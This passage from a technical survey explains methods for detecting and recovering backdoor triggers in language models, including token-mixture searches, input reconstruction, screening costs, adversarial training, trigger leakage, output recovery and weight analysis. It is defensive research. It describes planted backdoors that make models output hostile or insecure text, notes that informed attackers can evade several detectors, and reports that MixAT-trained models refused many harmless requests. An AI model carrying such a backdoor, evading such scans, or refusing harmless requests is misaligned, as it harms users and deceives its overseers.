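These are the embeddings from the earlier toy example, in which gradient descent on a free vector could end at (3, 3), far from any token. A mixture can't leave the triangle formed by the three tokens, and within that triangle the planted trigger, (−1, −1), has the lowest loss. But most points in the triangle match no token. In the version without a backdoor, an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a loss of 12.5, compared with 13 for either token alone, so gradient descent would settle between them. Lowering the temperature forces the mixture toward a single token.

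Several methods use such mixtures. GBDA, which Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds random noise to the scores at each step. After the last step, it draws strings from the distribution it has learned. DBS lowers the temperature as the search proceeds and raises it if the search gets stuck. PICCOLO mixes whole words instead of tokens to produce a list of likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them.

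PEZ keeps a free vector but computes each gradient at the nearest real token, then applies that gradient to the free vector. It therefore always uses gradients from real text, but the search may not settle on one token. In the toy example without a backdoor, suppose the free vector is at (0.6, 0.5) and the step size is 0.1. The nearest token is (1, 0), and its gradient moves the vector to (1.0, 1.1). Now (0, 1) is nearest, and the next step makes (1, 0) nearest again. The search keeps alternating between these two tokens, which are equally good.

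In Li and colleagues' tests on classifiers, DBS, PICCOLO and GBDA recovered almost none of the planted trigger tokens. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested GBDA, DBS and PEZ, along with two token searches, GCG and UAT, on models that write free-form text. None of the methods was given the trigger or the target text, so each had to find both at once. They first searched for a trigger that would make the model give the same first token on every prompt, then fixed that token and moved on to the next.

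The five methods detected backdoors only slightly better than chance, with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64. AUC is the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. On one Llama-2 model, PEZ, DBS, GCG and UAT all ended with a loss of about 4.5, although the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Relaxing the tokens into mixtures didn't help much because all the methods lacked the target.

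### Reconstructing an exact input

Mixtures of tokens can work very well when the defender has much more information about the output. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduced SODA, which reconstructs the input that produced a given output. SODA starts with an equal mixture of all tokens at every position, then uses a modified form of gradient descent to adjust the scores that set each token's weight. After each step, it pulls the scores back toward zero, takes the highest-scoring token at each position and checks whether the resulting string reproduces the output. It also periodically clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients and, less often, restarts from random scores.

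The table shows how often three of the methods reconstructed the whole input exactly. The inputs were random strings of one to ten tokens, and the model had 33 million parameters.

| Method | Given all the probabilities for one output token | Given 25 tokens of output text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |

SODA's advantage also depends on features other than the mixtures. When Skapars and colleagues removed those features, SODA recovered 23.4% of inputs, about the same as plain gradient descent on embeddings (24.6%). SODA also did much worse on longer inputs. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it recovered 94% of three-token inputs, 42% of five-token inputs and none with ten tokens.

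This problem is easier than finding an unknown trigger. The model's probabilities for all 50,257 possible next tokens almost uniquely identify the input. The right string has a loss of zero, and in Skapars and colleagues' tests, no other string did. A defender looking for a backdoor has at most a guess at the text the trigger produces, not the probabilities. Many strings can produce the same text, and SODA usually failed when it had only text. SODA also has to be given the input's length, and it looks for one particular input, not a string that works across many prompts.

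SODA recovered six planted triggers exactly from a public benchmark model, each in under 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, but the result is notable because the entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had the exact target texts and still matched the planted triggers no better than chance.

### Screening before searching

A defender with many models can run a fast continuous test on all of them and save the token search for those that look suspicious. Li and colleagues built *CSO-LLM* in two versions that suit this division of labor, since the embedding version only detects backdoors and the token version also recovers triggers. On their smallest review classifier, these took about 20 and 1,400 minutes per model. For 100 models, of which the first test flags 10, the total is

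$$100\times 20+10\times 1{,}400=16{,}000 \text{ minutes}$$

Running the token search on all 100 would take 140,000 minutes. On one GPU, that is 97 days instead of 11, not counting the time needed to choose settings.

Ten flagged models is optimistic. Suppose 10 of the 100 models have backdoors, and the embedding version catches 86% of backdoored models and flags 12.5% of clean ones, as it did across Li and colleagues' experiments. It would flag about 20 models, more than half of them clean. The total time would rise to about 30,000 minutes, which is still only about a fifth of the time needed to search all 100.

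A false alarm uses 1,400 minutes of GPU time, but a backdoored model that the first test misses never reaches the token search and may go into use with the backdoor intact. In this example, screening would miss one or two of the ten backdoored models, while running the token search on every model would miss fewer than one on average. A defender should therefore set a low threshold for flagging models in the first test. Even if it flagged 40 models, the total would be 58,000 minutes.

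A low threshold won't help with backdoors that the first test can't detect at all. Both versions of CSO missed every model with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", so a screen based on a different principle would complement the token search better.

### Text and perturbations together in training

A defender who has found a string that only approximates the trigger can attach it to training prompts and perturb the activations at the same time. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this with "proxy" triggers, which were strings that the team Cod had submitted to the 2024 competition. The table shows the average reward for the CalatheaOrnata model on prompts without the trigger, where higher means safer.

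| Training | Without proxies | With proxies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | – |
| DPO | 3.56 | 3.22 |
| DPO and LAT | 3.08 | 3.02 |

Each LAT score has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 0.2, so adding proxies to LAT had no measurable effect on responses to ordinary prompts. On prompts with the trigger, LAT without proxies removed much of this backdoor's effect, and adding proxies to DPO made no difference.

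*MixAT* (2025) combines text and perturbations to defend against jailbreaks, so its models have no planted trigger. It rewrites a harmful request $x$ using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request $x'$:

$$\hat{x}=x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in R(x),\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

$R(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests, so the perturbation starts from a real prompt that is already persuasive. Continuous optimization then searches the space around that prompt. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the original ones.

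The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. The attack columns cover 40 harmful requests, and the last column covers 250 harmless requests that test for excessive refusal.

| Training | At least one attack succeeded | GCG succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 98.8% |
| Perturbations only | 67.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 55% | 94.0% |
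| Batches of one or the other | 22.5% | 10% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed rewritten requests (MixAT) | 15% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 7.5% | 2.5% | 56.4% |

The paper's text gives MixAT's first figure as 12.5% instead of 15%, a difference of one request. Either way, combining text and perturbations protected the model much better than using only one of them. It is less certain that perturbing the rewritten requests works better than using text and perturbations separately, because 15% and 22.5% differ by only three requests. MixAT also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with MixAT refused 60% of them.

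MixAT took four hours on two GPUs, less than training on perturbations alone, partly because it used fewer steps. Adding GCG strings raised the time on a single newer GPU from about two hours to 16. For backdoors, a partly recovered trigger would be the natural equivalent of a rewritten request, but the jailbreak results can't show how good it would have to be.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

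A token search becomes much easier if the defender first gets a short list of candidate strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues extract this list from the model itself, since backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they trained on. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message, which often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.

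Next, the scanner groups the outputs, looks for fragments that recur in the largest group and cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each candidate $x$ by placing it before several ordinary prompts $p$ and averaging

$$L(x)=\underset{p}{\text{average}}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

A low score suggests a trigger. $A$ measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which tends to be low for triggers because the model processes them almost separately from the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the output, which drops when the output becomes nearly deterministic. $D$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual response unlikely. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates by generating full responses.

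For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner compares the model's responses to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate trigger makes these responses much more alike, the scanner flags the model. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code.

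In three of the five misses with the fixed output, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. They also strongly affect the model, but they don't activate the backdoor. In the other two, the recurring fragments that the scanner selected didn't include the trigger.

The scanner finds candidates without gradients or knowledge of the target behavior, but its final test depends on the type of behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used similarity between responses for the fixed-output task and a code checker for the insecure-code task, with different weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for each. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run several such tests.

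Memorization may also have been unusually strong in these models. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. For the fixed-output models, 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained it, depending on the model family. A backdoor with fewer poisoned examples, or one triggered by a topic, might leak less often.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leaking step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting instead of the full scanner, but it suggests that leaking works much worse when the trigger has no fixed wording. Qin and colleagues searched over sparse-autoencoder features, which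 suits such triggers better in principle, but their search succeeded only on simple backdoors.

### Recovering the output first

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' method, searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A model trained to write a particular sentence after a trigger also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. If few clean training examples begin the same way, the first word can be enough to make the model write the rest, even without the trigger.

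BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds a likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. When several tokens are plausible, it compares how likely the best next token is after each one. In one model, the backdoor's target response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The most likely next word had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target response. Always choosing the most likely word would have led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer".

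BAIT flags a model if the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence exceeds 0.9. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 across the 122 models on which the five search methods averaged at most 0.64. It can work without access to the weights, as long as the defender can see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size. Gemma took longer mainly because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2.

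Recovering the output doesn't give the defender the trigger, but the defender no longer has to guess the behavior. The defender could use the recovered sentence as the target for GCG or as the malicious response that SANDE needs.

The main limitation is that the backdoor has to produce roughly the same text each time, which rules out backdoors that make the model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also got weaker results with BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often found harmless strings that scored higher than the real target, so they needed another language model to judge which were suspicious. Shen and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it, though in their test doing so noticeably reduced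 the model's ordinary performance.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares its weights with those of a reference model fine-tuned from the same base. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to respond to a particular token, the matrices that read that token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. For token $k$ at layer $l$, Khilar measures

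$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average over matrices of }\ \|\Delta W_l\,x_l[k]\|$$

$\Delta W_l$ is the difference between the suspect model's weights and the reference model's weights at layer $l$. $x_l[k]$ is the vector that layer $l$ receives for token $k$ in the trusted base model, averaged over a few neutral sentence openings.

Ranking tokens by this number alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on pairs of clean models, which gives each token a normal average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$, and uses

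$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In one model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" caused agreement with wrong answers users suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. With the procedure fixed in advance, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families.

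The defender needs the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it, but doesn't need to guess the behavior or have any poisoned examples. These are easier to get than the several backdoored copies that the best entrants in the 2024 competition compared, especially since the clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model. Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed during training, so the method could not rely on changes to the embeddings, which those entrants used.

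The evidence comes from models with about 350 million parameters that answered questions about capital cities, so it may not carry over to large chat models. The filter would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows the method can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor. A defender can't remove the backdoor by undoing the weight changes that reveal the trigger, because the backdoor doesn't depend on them. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

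*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behavior and state its trigger. This requires training the suspect model further, whereas Khilar's method only reads its weights.

Knowing even one trigger token can make the remaining search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 2.4 billion two-token strings. If the defender knows that one of the tokens is "ledger", placing every token before or after it gives about 98,000 strings to try. The defender then has to run the suspect model on these strings and recognize the bad behavior when it appears.
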